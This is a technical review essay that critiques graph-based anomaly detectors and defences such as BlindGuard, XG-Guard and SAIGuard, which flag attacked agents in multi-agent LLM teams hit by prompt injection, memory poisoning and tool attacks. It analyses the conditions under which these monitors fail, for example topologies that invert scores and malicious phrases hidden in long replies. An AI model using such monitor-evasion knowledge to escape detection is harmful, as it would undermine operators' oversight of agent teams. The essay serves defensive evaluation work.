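To apply a general graph anomaly detector to a multi-agent system, Shi and colleagues treat agent outputs as nodes and communication links as edges. The BlindGuard and XG-Guard papers use Sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model, to turn each agent's reply into the feature vector xᵢ. The detector learns from clean conversations and then scores the agents of an attacked team. The defence always flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their links before the next round.

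The people who adapted the detectors to agent graphs knew two of them, DOMINANT and PREM, well. Kaize Ding, the first author of the DOMINANT paper, co-authored XG-Guard, and Junjun Pan is the first author of both PREM and XG-Guard. Qiao and Pang had no part in any of the three agent papers. But knowing a method well can't remove the mismatches between its assumptions and the new graphs, and there are several.

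In their original setting, PREM and TAM train on the same graph they later search, including its anomalies. On agent teams, they train on clean data, which should help, but they must then apply what they learned to new conversations about other questions. In the XG-Guard paper, Pan and colleagues argue that general detectors usually assume one consistent pattern of normal behaviour, whereas a normal reply in a team depends on what the team is discussing. For example, honest answers about fox hunting and fractions look very different.

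Scalability and training speed also matter little when the graph is a team of eight agents. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) criticises methods like DOMINANT for needing the full adjacency and feature matrices, which makes them impractical on large graphs. PREM's main selling point was speed, and it trained nine times faster than the most efficient rival on the ACM benchmark graph.

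Small graphs make averages less reliable. In an eight-agent chain or star, TAM must estimate the mean distance between neighbours from seven links. A leaf in a star has only one neighbour, so its "average" similarity to its neighbours is a single comparison.

Attackers are also far more common in agent graphs than anomalies are in the graphs these methods were designed for. Qiao and Pang assume that normal nodes vastly outnumber abnormal ones, but the usual agent test has five honest agents and three attackers. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 are two honest agents, 3 are two attackers and 15 are mixed, so about 54% of the links in a random topology will join an honest agent to an attacker. TAM's trimming treats these links as exceptions, even though they are the majority.

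Qiao and Pang also explain that anomalies in ordinary graphs rarely resemble one another, because there are many ways to be abnormal. But the attackers in a simulated team follow the same script, so their replies may be at least as similar to one another as those of honest agents. If so, TAM would give them lower anomaly scores for agreeing with one another.

The PREM paper by Pan and colleagues lists three signs of an abnormal node: features unlike those of its neighbours, atypical interactions with other nodes, and unusual substructures. Only the first can appear in these agent tests. Shi and colleagues, for example, use fixed templates for the chain, tree and star, so corrupting a leaf does not change its links. Its row in the adjacency matrix has the same form as an honest leaf's, so reconstructing that row cannot show whether the agent is honest.

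DOMINANT's link error can still differ between two leaves, because it predicts links from the agents' vectors, which depend on what the agents wrote. But this may make detection worse. The decoder predicts a link wherever two vectors are similar, which is reasonable in a social network, where strangers usually differ. In a team, all the honest agents are answering the same question, so their vectors will be similar whether or not they exchange messages. DOMINANT then counts an error for every pair of honest agents that agree but aren't linked. TAM's training has a related problem, since it pushes the vectors of unlinked agents apart even if both are honest.

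DOMINANT also handles one-way channels poorly. Because zᵢ·zⱼ equals zⱼ·zᵢ, its decoder must predict the same strength in both directions. If agent 2 receives messages from agent 1 but sends none back, the correct entries are 1 and 0, and the best the decoder can do is predict 0.5 for both. In a one-way chain, each of the six middle agents has two such links and each end agent has only one. The link error therefore makes the middle agents look more suspicious, whichever agent is under attack. Treating every channel as two-way would avoid this, but the agent papers do not say whether their version of DOMINANT does so.

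The adapted detectors can still work against some attacks. Under the tool attack, Miao and colleagues measured AUCs of 84.63% to 89.33% for DOMINANT and 85.78% to 93.78% for PREM. BlindGuard scored 79.56% to 93.78%, and both DOMINANT and PREM beat it on the chain and the random graph. A reply that passes on an instruction to look up someone's personal data is probably so unlike an ordinary reply that most comparisons will detect it. TAM did worse, with AUCs of 52.00% to 71.11%.

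Under memory poisoning, DOMINANT did much worse than guessing, with an AUC between 36.44% and 40.44% on CSQA. When Pan and colleagues repeated the test for the XG-Guard paper, its AUC was even lower, between 27.11% and 32.89%. DOMINANT evidently found the attacked agents easier to rebuild than the honest ones. Reversing its scores in the second test would have given AUCs of 67% to 73%, close to BlindGuard's 71% to 78%. An operator without labelled attacks couldn't know that the scores needed reversing, so this wouldn't help DOMINANT in practice. But it does show that the vectors held useful information, which DOMINANT misread because it assumes that anomalies are harder to rebuild.

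Researchers had criticised that assumption long before anyone applied it to agents. In *Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Yixin Liu and colleagues objected that the goal of rebuilding a graph is not directly related to finding anomalies.

### A star that defeats comparison with neighbours

A detector's result for an agent can depend heavily on which other agents it compares that agent with. For example, suppose that in an eight-agent star the hub and two leaves are under attack, and the other five leaves are honest. Suppose also that all honest replies have the same vector, and all attacked replies have another at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then 1 between two agents of the same kind and 0 between two agents of different kinds.

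An honest leaf has only one neighbour, the attacked hub, so its affinity with its neighbours is 0. An attacked leaf has the same neighbour, so its affinity is 1. The hub has seven neighbours, two of them attacked, so its affinity is 2/7. A detector that flags the three agents with the lowest affinity flags three honest leaves and misses all three attacked agents. Its AUC is 0%, because every attacked agent looks more normal than every honest one.

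We can instead compare each agent with all seven others, whether or not they exchange messages. An honest agent resembles four of them, so its mean similarity is 4/7. An attacked agent resembles two, so its mean is 2/7. Flagging the three agents with the lowest means now catches all three attackers, and the AUC is 100%. BlindGuard's formula also counts each agent's similarity to itself. This changes the means to 5/8 and 3/8 but leaves the ranking the same.

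| Agent | Affinity with neighbours | PREM match, k = 1 | PREM match, k = 2 | Mean similarity to all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest leaf (five) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 4/7 |
| Attacked leaf (two) | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 2/7 |
| Attacked hub | 2/7 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 2/7 |

The two PREM columns show the results of applying its blending formula to the raw vectors, before the linear layers are trained. With k = 1, PREM fails as neighbour affinity does. With k = 2, features travel two steps, so each leaf's surroundings include the other leaves as well as the hub. The honest leaves then match their surroundings best, and PREM catches all three attackers. The choice of k can therefore make PREM entirely wrong or entirely right, but none of the agent papers reports the k it used.

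TAM's trimming doesn't help here. If all vectors have length 1, the distance between an honest and an attacked reply is √2, or about 1.41, and the distance between two attacked replies is 0. The mean over the seven links is 1.01. TAM's rule removes all five links between the hub and the honest leaves, because each is the longest link of both agents it joins. These are the mixed links that Qiao and Pang want to remove, but the honest leaves now have no neighbours, and the three attackers form the only connected group.

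DOMINANT's link error is also misleading in this example, because it is higher for honest leaves than for attacked ones. If the raw vectors are used in place of the short ones, the error is about 1.70 for an honest leaf, 1.36 for an attacked leaf and 1.18 for the hub. The honest leaves have the largest error because each resembles four other leaves that it isn't linked to. The feature error might correct this, depending on how well the network rebuilds each kind of reply.

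The example is deliberately hard on local methods. If the hub is honest and three leaves are attacked, neighbour affinity is 0 for the attacked leaves, 4/7 for the hub and 1 for the honest leaves, so the ranking is perfect. If the attacked agents were chosen at random, the hub would be corrupted in 37.5% of teams. Neighbour affinity would have an AUC of 0% in those teams and 100% in the rest, or 62.5% on average.

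TAM's measured results on the star are surprisingly close to this figure. Its AUC averages 64.8% over the six combinations of attack and task in Miao and colleagues' tests, and 64.4% in the XG-Guard paper. This may be a coincidence, because TAM scores learned vectors, and real replies are never so neatly separated.

The example does not explain TAM's results on the random topology. There, each agent's neighbours are a random sample of the team, so honest agents would have an average affinity of 4/7 and attacked agents 2/7, the same as when each agent is compared with everyone. Neighbour affinity should therefore do comfortably better than guessing, but TAM's AUC on random graphs was 45.33% to 52.00% in Miao and colleagues' tests. Something other than the choice of neighbours must be lowering its score. The mixed links may be one cause, since Qiao and Pang themselves warn that a graph neural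 network blurs the difference between normal and abnormal nodes when it passes information along such links.

### BlindGuard's encoder and artificial attackers

Miao and colleagues name two gaps between general detectors and agent teams. The detectors look mainly at a node's local surroundings, and they expect anomalies to show up in the structure of the graph, whereas an attacked agent differs in what it writes. BlindGuard addresses the first gap with an encoder that describes each agent on three levels:

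zᵢ = g( xᵢ ‖ Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ xⱼ ‖ (1/N) Σₖ xₖ )

The sign ‖ joins vectors end to end. The first part is the embedding of the agent's own reply, the second combines its neighbours' replies using weights Âᵢⱼ from the scaled adjacency matrix, and the third is the average reply of the whole team. A small neural network g condenses all three into the vector zᵢ.

The team average is a reference point for comparing agents. It can't identify an attacker by itself because it is the same for every agent. In the star above, an honest leaf disagrees with its only neighbour, which looks suspicious on its own, but the leaf agrees with most of the team. Miao and colleagues found that removing either the neighbour part or the team part made detection worse on PoisonRAG, and removing both made it much worse.

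To train g without real attacks, BlindGuard makes artificial ones. It picks some agents in a clean conversation and adds noise to the embeddings of their replies:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α ‖xᵢ‖ · εᵢ / ‖εᵢ‖

In this formula, the bars stand for the length of a vector. The vector εᵢ contains random numbers from a normal distribution, and dividing it by its length leaves only a random direction. The noise is then α times as long as the original embedding. Training pulls the vectors zᵢ of honest agents together, pulls those of corrupted agents together, and pushes the two groups apart. At test time, BlindGuard gives the highest anomaly scores to agents that are least similar on average to the team.

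A larger α makes the artificial attackers' embeddings differ more from the originals. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given vector, so the cosine similarity between the original and corrupted embeddings is about 1/√(1 + α²). The table combines this estimate with the AUCs that Miao and colleagues report for the random topology.

| α | Approximate similarity to the original reply | AUC, prompt injection on CSQA | AUC, memory poisoning on PoisonRAG |
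|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.9996 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 62.7 | 68.9 |

With α = 0.03, the corrupted replies are almost identical to the originals, so the network learns nothing useful. The replies are mostly noise at α = 10, and the network can then distinguish them from the originals too easily for the training to prepare it for a real attacker. Miao and colleagues use α = 0.8 throughout.

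Random noise is a crude model of an attacker who writes fluent sentences about the question at hand. BlindGuard's formula makes every direction of the noise equally likely, and the reply affects only the noise's length. Yet in an appendix, Miao and colleagues call their corrupted examples semantics-aware and deny that BlindGuard relies mainly on noise with no preferred direction. If BlindGuard works on real attacks, it is probably because training on artificial attackers teaches the network to keep honest replies close together, rather than because those attackers resemble real ones.

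### XG-Guard's scores for single tokens

An embedding of a whole reply can hide a short malicious passage. If an agent slips one request for a password into a long, helpful answer, the embedding mostly reflects the harmless text. XG-Guard (Pan et al., ACL 2026) therefore also embeds each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

XG-Guard passes the two levels through separate graph neural networks. In a star graph, every leaf has the same neighbour, so mixing in that neighbour's vector would make honest and attacked leaves more alike. XG-Guard adds each agent's original vector back after the mixing to preserve the difference.

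It then averages the vectors of all the agents into two prototypes of the conversation's theme, one for whole replies and one for tokens. An agent's reply score is the distance between its vector and the reply prototype, and its token score is the average distance between its tokens and the token prototype. Pan and colleagues give the inner product as an example of a distance, but it grows as vectors become more alike, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the sign.

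XG-Guard trains its networks on clean conversations to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to reject the theme of another. Pan and colleagues took this loss from PREM, and their main change was to match an agent with its whole team instead of matching a node with its neighbourhood. In the idealised star, this ranks agents in the same order as BlindGuard, because the average of five honest and three attacked vectors has an inner product of 5/8 with an honest vector and 3/8 with an attacked one.

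Combining the two scores turned out to be delicate. XG-Guard first puts both on a common scale, then computes

s = ŝˢ + Cov(ŝˢ, ŝᵗ) · ŝᵗ

where ŝˢ is the scaled reply score, ŝᵗ is the scaled token score and Cov is their covariance, which is negative when agents with high reply scores tend to have low token scores. Pan and colleagues added this weight because a few striking malicious phrases can pull the token prototype towards the attackers, so that honest agents look abnormal.

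Suppose the covariance is −0.8, and an attacked agent has a reply score of 1.2 and a token score of −1.0. A plain average of the two scores is 0.1, which looks harmless. XG-Guard's formula gives 1.2 + (−0.8 × −1.0) = 2.0, because the negative weight makes the misleading token score raise the total.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard with parts of the method removed. Under the tool attack on a tree-shaped graph, the full method had an AUC of 99.56%. Using reply scores alone reduced it to 90.67%, and using a plain average of the token and reply scores reduced it to 48.27%. So token scores help only if something corrects their direction, and XG-Guard uses the reply score to do that. If the reply score ranks the agents wrongly, the formula will adjust the token score to match that ranking.

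The token scores also show an operator why XG-Guard flagged an agent. In Pan and colleagues' examples, it highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation too, because a comma's embedding carries some of the meaning of the surrounding words.

In the XG-Guard paper's tests, XG-Guard's reply scores alone gave a higher AUC than BlindGuard in 18 of 24 combinations of attack, task and topology. With prompt injection on CSQA, their AUC was 80.36% to 80.44%, compared with 50.67% to 54.22% for PREM. XG-Guard's use of the whole team instead of the neighbourhood probably accounts for much of that difference, though the two methods differ in other ways.

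The reduced version also scores almost the same on every topology. Its AUC under the tool attack is 90.67% on all four, and the four values differ by at most 0.35 points in any test. If the links between agents contributed much to these scores, the scores would probably change when the links do. This version still includes the graph neural network, but the network seems to have little influence on which agents look suspicious.

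### How far untrained embeddings get

Miao and colleagues ran another ablation that helps us judge whether the general detectors got a fair test. They removed BlindGuard's encoder and all its training, and computed the mean similarity between each agent and its team directly from the Sentence-BERT embeddings, without access to the graph. The table compares this version's AUC on CSQA, in per cent, with those of the full detectors.

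| Attack and topology | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM | Untrained embeddings | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 47.11 | 50.67 | 55.11 | 67.56 | 80.00 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 44.89 | 50.67 | 53.78 | 67.56 | 74.67 |
| Prompt injection, star | 38.22 | 56.89 | 57.33 | 66.22 | 85.78 |
| Prompt injection, random | 46.67 | 52.44 | 45.33 | 77.78 | 75.11 |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 36.44 | 68.89 | 51.11 | 72.89 | 73.78 |
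| Memory poisoning, tree | 40.44 | 64.44 | 54.67 | 71.44 | 72.89 |
| Memory poisoning, star | 36.44 | 70.22 | 61.33 | 71.56 | 76.44 |
| Memory poisoning, random | 38.22 | 64.44 | 52.00 | 74.67 | 75.56 |

The untrained embeddings beat DOMINANT, PREM and TAM in all eight rows. Some leads are small, such as 1.34 points over PREM on the star with memory poisoning, but the gap is more than 25 points on the random graph with prompt injection.

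The untrained version has a higher AUC than BlindGuard with prompt injection on the random graph, although Miao and colleagues call it consistently inferior. It also beats every BlindGuard setting in the α test on that graph. With α = 0.03, training lowered the AUC from 77.78% to about 52%, so training on poorly chosen artificial attackers can evidently be worse than no training.

Under prompt injection, the best general detector, TAM, has an average AUC of 52.9% over the four topologies, compared with 69.8% for the untrained embeddings and 78.9% for BlindGuard. So about two thirds of BlindGuard's lead over TAM comes from comparing each agent's reply with the whole team's, and one third from the encoder and its training. Under memory poisoning, the averages are 67.0% for PREM, 72.6% for the untrained embeddings and 74.7% for BlindGuard, so training adds only about two points.

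The results are less clear for harm. The untrained version had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than all three general detectors in six of the eight rows. But with prompt injection on the tree, its ASR was 29.67%, higher than DOMINANT's 27.00%, TAM's 26.00% and PREM's 22.67%. TAM also did slightly better on the chain, with 27.33% against 28.33%. BlindGuard had a lower ASR than the untrained version in seven rows, by up to 5.67 points, so its training seems to have some practical use.

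The ablation covers only CSQA. Under the tool attack, where DOMINANT and PREM match BlindGuard, nobody has reported how well untrained embeddings would do.

The published comparison is fair enough for an operator who wants to know whether an existing graph detector will protect a team of agents. It shows that DOMINANT, PREM and TAM, used in this way, miss many persuasive attackers. It is much weaker evidence for the particular designs of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, because a one-line rule closes most of the gap between BlindGuard and the general detectors.

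### The baselines that are missing

Every main results table should include that one-line rule, because if a new detector can't clearly beat it, the graph and the training are unnecessary. Miao and colleagues report it only in an appendix, and the XG-Guard and SAIGuard papers don't list it among their baselines.

PREM and TAM should also be tested with a second adaptation, in which the detector's graph differs from the communication graph. An experimenter could leave the team's channels as they are but give the detector a complete graph, in which every agent is a neighbour of every other. On the raw vectors of the example star, TAM's score for each agent would then be its mean similarity to all the others, which is 4/7 for honest agents and 2/7 for attacked ones. PREM with k = 1 would give 0.80 and 0.37 respectively. Both detectors would catch all three attackers. TAM's penalty for similarity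 between unlinked agents would no longer apply, since all agents would be linked. This change takes one line of code and would show how much of these detectors' poor performance comes from using message channels as edges.

An even simpler rule for multiple-choice questions is to flag the agents whose answer differs from the most common one. If three attackers argue for D, four honest agents answer B and one answers C, this rule flags the three attackers and one honest agent. It fails when honest agents often disagree, and it can't handle open-ended questions or tool attacks. But on CSQA and MMLU, comparing a detector with this rule would show whether the detector learns anything from the text beyond the letter each agent chose.

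The tests in the XG-Guard paper also omit two newer general detectors that Pan and colleagues cite, both published in 2025: HUGE, an affinity-based method, and FreeGAD, which needs no training. FreeGAD would be an especially useful comparison because one of the main difficulties for PREM and TAM on agent teams is that they are trained on one set of conversations and tested on another.

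## Do the defences get the same information and tuning?

The general detectors struggled partly because they were designed for other kinds of graphs. The four defences designed for agent teams don't have that problem, but they differ in what they learn from, what they read during a run and how they determine how much to flag.

| Defence | Learns from | Reads during a run | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
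| G-Safeguard | Conversations with labelled attackers | Replies so far and the messages on each link | Agents with a high attack probability; in BlindGuard's tests, the top three |
| BlindGuard | Clean conversations | Current replies | The top three agents |
| XG-Guard | Clean conversations | Current replies, whole and token by token | The top three agents |
| SAIGuard | Clean conversations | Roles, memories, tools, past exchanges and incoming messages | Anything above a threshold set on clean conversations |

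Shi and colleagues let SAIGuard inspect a malicious prompt before the agent acts on it, whereas the other three defences see only what the agent writes afterwards. A prompt that orders an agent to argue for a false answer is probably easier to recognise than a well-argued reply for that answer. This access may explain part of SAIGuard's large lead under memory poisoning, where its average ASR was 3.36%, against 38.99% for the next best defence, XG-Guard. The access can't be decisive everywhere, because the two were almost level under prompt injection, at 8.49% and 9.06%. Testing a version of BlindGuard that reads the same prompts and memories would show how much the access helps.

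XG-Guard may have a less obvious advantage. It scales its reply and token scores by their mean and standard deviation over a batch of conversations before combining them. If Pan and colleagues tested it on batches of attacked teams, each team's scores depended partly on other teams under the same attack. An operator watching a single team has no such batch, and one watching many teams would mostly see clean conversations.

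### Training with and without labelled attacks

Miao and colleagues say operators may lack labelled attacks because real attacks are rare and disguised, which leaves few good examples to annotate, and because attackers keep changing their methods.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues didn't collect real attacks either, and labelling took no extra work because they had planted the attackers themselves. An operator could also plant attackers in a copy of its own team. The second reason is harder to answer, because a simulation covers only the attacks the operator has thought of.

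Miao and colleagues tested this with a transfer experiment on CSQA. They took versions of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard trained in the prompt-injection setting and ran them against memory poisoning. The table compares these results with G-Safeguard's in the main experiment, where its training apparently included memory attacks. Each cell gives AUC, then ASR after three rounds, in per cent.

| Topology | G-Safeguard, main experiment | G-Safeguard, transferred | BlindGuard, transferred |
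|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.67 / 7.67 | 59.56 / 19.00 | 73.33 / 9.00 |
| Tree | 93.78 / 6.67 | 60.44 / 16.70 | 78.67 / 8.00 |
| Star | 96.44 / 1.67 | 64.00 / 10.67 | 75.56 / 7.33 |
| Random | 95.56 / 5.00 | 60.44 / 13.33 | 78.22 / 13.33 |

Which of the three AUCs for the chain is relevant depends on what the operator prepared for. The 94.67% applies to an operator who expects memory poisoning and can simulate it. The 59.56% applies if the operator prepared G-Safeguard for prompt injection and then met memory poisoning. The 73.33% is BlindGuard's AUC, for an operator who didn't prepare for any particular attack.

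G-Safeguard is therefore an upper bound only for attacks that resemble its training examples. It probably learned to recognise agents that push an answer insistently, but an agent with a poisoned memory has the same instructions as an ordinary assistant.

The transfer was a milder test for BlindGuard because its training contains no attacks, so only the clean conversations could differ between the two settings. Its AUC on the chain hardly changed, from 73.78% in the main experiment to 73.33%. That stability is an advantage, but it results largely from how BlindGuard trains.

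Miao and colleagues train G-Safeguard on prompt injection and test it on memory poisoning. They don't report the reverse, or results for a G-Safeguard trained on several attacks at once. A sensible operator would train it on every attack they can simulate, so the fairest test would be to train G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tool attacks together and use memory poisoning only for testing.

Shi and colleagues also describe G-Safeguard as supervised, but they don't state which attacks its training covered. Readers therefore can't tell whether it was trained on all four of the attacks included in its average ASR in their comparison.

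Clean conversations are also privileged information. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard all need records of a team that nobody was attacking, but an operator who collects ordinary logs can't be sure they are clean. A useful test would mix attacked conversations into the training data, at say 1%, 5% and 10% of the total, and measure how quickly each detector gets worse as that share rises.

### The known number of attackers

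BlindGuard and XG-Guard flag exactly three agents because the experimenters corrupted exactly three. Miao and colleagues defend fixing the number because some general detectors give almost every agent a high score, so a simple threshold would flag nearly the whole team and stop all communication. Fixing the number also prevents any method from gaining an advantage through a better-chosen threshold. Pan and colleagues kept the same number to make their results comparable.

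Giving every detector the same hint solves one fairness problem, but the hint helps some detectors more than others. Miao and colleagues also ran the defences with a budget of two, apparently under prompt injection on MMLU, since the undefended figures match that test. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, averaged over the four topologies. Without a defence, it was 37.58%.

| Defence | Three flags | Two flags |
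|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 18.50 | 25.00 |
| BlindGuard | 21.75 | 27.67 |
| DOMINANT | 24.92 | 31.75 |
| TAM | 28.08 | 29.08 |
| PREM | 29.25 | 32.84 |

With two flags, at least one attacker stays connected however good the detector is. BlindGuard's lead over TAM shrinks from 6.33 points with three flags to 1.41 with two, and TAM overtakes DOMINANT. A third flag helps only if it often marks an attacker, which may be why TAM does only slightly worse without it. On the tree, TAM had a slightly lower ASR than BlindGuard (22.00% against 22.67%).

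Miao and colleagues replaced the budget with a threshold of 0.5 on the anomaly score, to show that BlindGuard can work without knowing the number of attackers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CSQA after three rounds, in per cent.

| Topology | Prompt injection, threshold | Prompt injection, top three | Memory poisoning, threshold | Memory poisoning, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
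| Chain | 22.41 | 23.67 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Tree | 24.00 | 24.00 | 6.67 | 7.67 |
| Star | 27.00 | 22.00 | 15.67 | 9.33 |
| Random | 29.31 | 30.00 | 15.00 | 8.67 |

The threshold does as well as the budget on the chain and tree, but worse in three of the four tests on the star and random graph. In seven of the eight tests, BlindGuard with a threshold still had a lower ASR than the best general detector with a budget of three. The exception is prompt injection on the tree, where the printed figure for PREM probably comes from the wrong round. So BlindGuard's advantage over the general detectors doesn't depend on the hint, at least on CSQA.

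The threshold itself is harder to interpret. BlindGuard's published score is the negative of an agent's average cosine similarity to the whole team, including itself. Suppose the vectors of three attackers all point in one direction and those of five honest agents all point in the opposite direction. Each attacker's average similarity is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25, so its score is 0.25. No arrangement of eight vectors can raise the average score of three agents above about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.5 on this scale could never catch all three attackers.

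Miao and colleagues must have rescaled the scores or used a different convention, but they don't say which. If they rescaled each team's scores to run from 0 to 1, the most unusual agent would always score 1, so the threshold would flag an agent even in a clean team, whereas on a fixed scale it could flag none. They also don't report how many agents the threshold flagged, so its good results on the chain could come from accurate detection or from cutting off more of the team.

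### False alarms in teams that nobody attacks

In a clean team of eight, a budget of three produces three false alarms, so every detector has a false-alarm rate of 37.5%, regardless of its quality. AUC can't compare detectors on a clean team either, because there are no attacked agents to rank.

Most teams in ordinary use will contain no attackers. Suppose an attacker corrupts three agents in one of every 100 tasks, and the defence checks each team once and always flags three agents. Over 100 tasks it will raise 300 flags, of which at most three will be correct. In the benchmark, where every team contains three attackers, the same defence could be right every time.

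Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard without attacks, but they measured accuracy, not false alarms. In the prompt-injection setting, unprotected teams answered 90.0% of questions correctly on every topology. With BlindGuard, accuracy was 88.3% on the random graph and unchanged on the others. In the memory setting, accuracy was 100% with and without BlindGuard. All the printed figures fit a test of 60 questions, in which case the drop from 90.0% to 88.3% is a single question.

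This is good news for anyone whose agents answer CSQA questions, but it doesn't show that BlindGuard avoided silencing honest agents. An agent can usually answer such a question by itself, and the team then takes a majority vote, so BlindGuard could silence three honest agents in every round without changing the result. The test would reveal more if each agent held one piece of the information needed for the answer, because silencing an honest agent would then remove information the team couldn't replace.

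SAIGuard has the most realistic rule of the four, since it sets its threshold without knowing the number of attackers. It learns to rebuild the states of clean teams, records the rebuilding errors and computes

τ = median + k · 1.4826 · MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 1.4826 · MAD estimates their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues chose k = 3, which places the threshold three standard deviations above the median. The chance that a clean error exceeds it is then about 0.14%.

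SAIGuard intervenes if any of eight agent errors or the error for the whole system exceeds its threshold. If these nine errors were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% of clean checks would trigger a false alarm. But squared errors often have a long upper tail. If they followed an exponential distribution instead, 5.9% of single errors would exceed the threshold, and about 42% of clean checks would trigger a false alarm. SAIGuard's errors are sums over many dimensions, which probably makes them less skewed than an exponential distribution, so the true rate may be nearer 1.2% than 42%.

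Shi and colleagues also compute the threshold from the conversations used to train the model. A model usually rebuilds its training examples better than new ones, so the threshold may be too low for new conversations. Computing it from separate clean conversations would avoid this.

On PoisonRAG, SAIGuard had 98.36% precision and 99.01% recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the defence flags. Shi and colleagues don't state how many of the tested messages were harmful. If three in eight were, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless messages. If only one in 1,000 messages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%.

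A proper test would set each detector's threshold on one collection of clean conversations and measure its false alarms on another. The researcher could require that each defence disturb no more than one clean team in 20, then compare how many attackers each one catches. Counting teams rather than agents matters because errors add up across a team. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest agents will disturb about 15% of clean teams of eight in a single round, if its errors are independent.

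The number of attackers should also vary from zero to three, without giving the defence that number. Some of the teams without attackers should discuss unfamiliar subjects or include specialists, because a detector may mistake any difference from its training conversations for an attack.

### Who receives the tuning effort?

Most detectors have settings the researcher must choose, such as the learning rate. If the researcher tries many settings for a new method and only one for each rival, the new method tends to win even when the designs are equally good.

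Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each measured AUC contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 results will be about 3.7 points too high on average. With five settings, the best will be about 2.3 points too high. The real overestimate would usually be smaller, because results from the same test questions tend to rise and fall together.

BlindGuard may have benefited in this way from the choice of its noise strength, α. Miao and colleagues chose 0.8, which was the best of the five values in their sensitivity test on both attacked datasets. The two AUCs at 0.8 also match the main results for the random topology after rounding, so the sensitivity test seems to use the test data. The paper reports no separate validation set (data used only to choose settings).

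This doesn't prove that they chose α = 0.8 because of these results, and choosing it that way would not explain BlindGuard's lead over the general detectors. With α = 0.3, BlindGuard's AUC on the random graph was still at least 10 points above theirs in both tests. They also used one value for every dataset and topology, which limited how closely they could fit α to the results. The choice of α matters more when two methods are only a few points apart.

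Pan and colleagues adjusted XG-Guard more closely to each test. On CSQA, they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for prompt injection but 0.00001 for memory poisoning. They also set the parameter that balances the two parts of XG-Guard's training loss five times as high for memory poisoning. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming couldn't choose between these settings.

The clean conversations may also differ between the two settings, so Pan and colleagues could have chosen the values without looking at attacks. But they don't explain the choice or report a validation set. Separate learning rates are also hard to reconcile with their statement that a single trained model generalises across topologies and attack types. They may mean one model for each dataset, used on all four topologies.

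The tuning of the baselines is even less clear. Miao and colleagues give all models a hidden dimension of 512, but neither they nor Pan and colleagues describe tuning DOMINANT, PREM or TAM. Shi and colleagues list SAIGuard's learning rate, number of layers and training length, but not those of the six baselines. The researchers may have tuned the baselines carefully, copied settings from earlier papers or used defaults meant for much larger graphs.

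SAIGuard's threshold setting is less open to this criticism. Shi and colleagues justify k = 3 by the three-sigma rule, a convention that predates their experiments. They also found that detection was stable for values of k from 2 to 4.

### Text encoders and running time

SAIGuard converts text into vectors with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer model than the Sentence-BERT used by its predecessors. Shi and colleagues don't say which encoder they gave the baselines. Readers could check the released code, but the paper should state the encoder because it may affect every score.

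Earlier results suggest that the encoder could matter a great deal. On CSQA, untrained Sentence-BERT vectors beat the three general detectors, so the vectors themselves contain much of the evidence about an attack. In Shi and colleagues' ablation, removing the simulation of communication, which is SAIGuard's central idea, lowered its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on PoisonRAG only from 98.68% to 95.95%. Most of the detection performance must therefore come from the rest of the system, which includes the encoder and the texts it encodes.

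To measure how much the encoder matters, a researcher would run SAIGuard with Sentence-BERT and its rivals with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, retraining each detector on the new vectors. If XG-Guard improved as much with the newer encoder as SAIGuard lost with the older one, much of the published gap in detection would be due to the choice of encoder.

Defences also differ in how much running time they add, though few figures have been published. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard added just under two seconds per question over three rounds, or about 6%. Writing the replies takes nearly all the time with or without it.

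BlindGuard compares every agent with every other, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the team size. For a team of eight and vectors of 512 numbers, the comparison needs about 33,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to the roughly two million in one layer of the encoder. The two would need about the same number in a team of 512.

XG-Guard must also process every token. Pan and colleagues show that the computation this requires grows with the square of the reply length, but they don't report a measured time. Shi and colleagues don't report one for SAIGuard either, although it sometimes makes an agent rewrite a message. That requires another call to the language model, which could easily take longer than BlindGuard's whole calculation. A fair comparison would report the extra seconds and extra model calls separately for clean and attacked teams.

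### Comparing defences within information classes

Comparisons should rank each defence against others with the same information and report how much additional information helps. Excluding G-Safeguard because it uses labels would be wasteful, as would denying SAIGuard access to prompts that an operator can easily read.

| Class | Available before the test | Possible entrants |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | Random flags, untrained embeddings |
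| Clean data | Conversations without attacks | BlindGuard, XG-Guard, SAIGuard, general detectors |
| Other attacks | Clean data and labelled attacks of other types | G-Safeguard |
| Same attack | Clean data and labelled attacks of the tested type | G-Safeguard |

Within each class, the researcher would run one round of tests in which the defences read only replies and another in which they may also read prompts and memories. No defence would know the number of attackers. The researcher should report any test with a fixed budget separately, as a measure of how well a detector ranks agents when it knows how many to flag.

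Researchers could also test BlindGuard in the classes with labels. Its training requires only a record of which agents in a conversation are corrupted, so they could replace the artificial attackers with real ones. They could also train G-Safeguard's network on clean conversations with BlindGuard's artificial noise added. Testing both networks with both kinds of training would show whether G-Safeguard's high AUC comes from its design or its labels, which the published comparisons don't establish.

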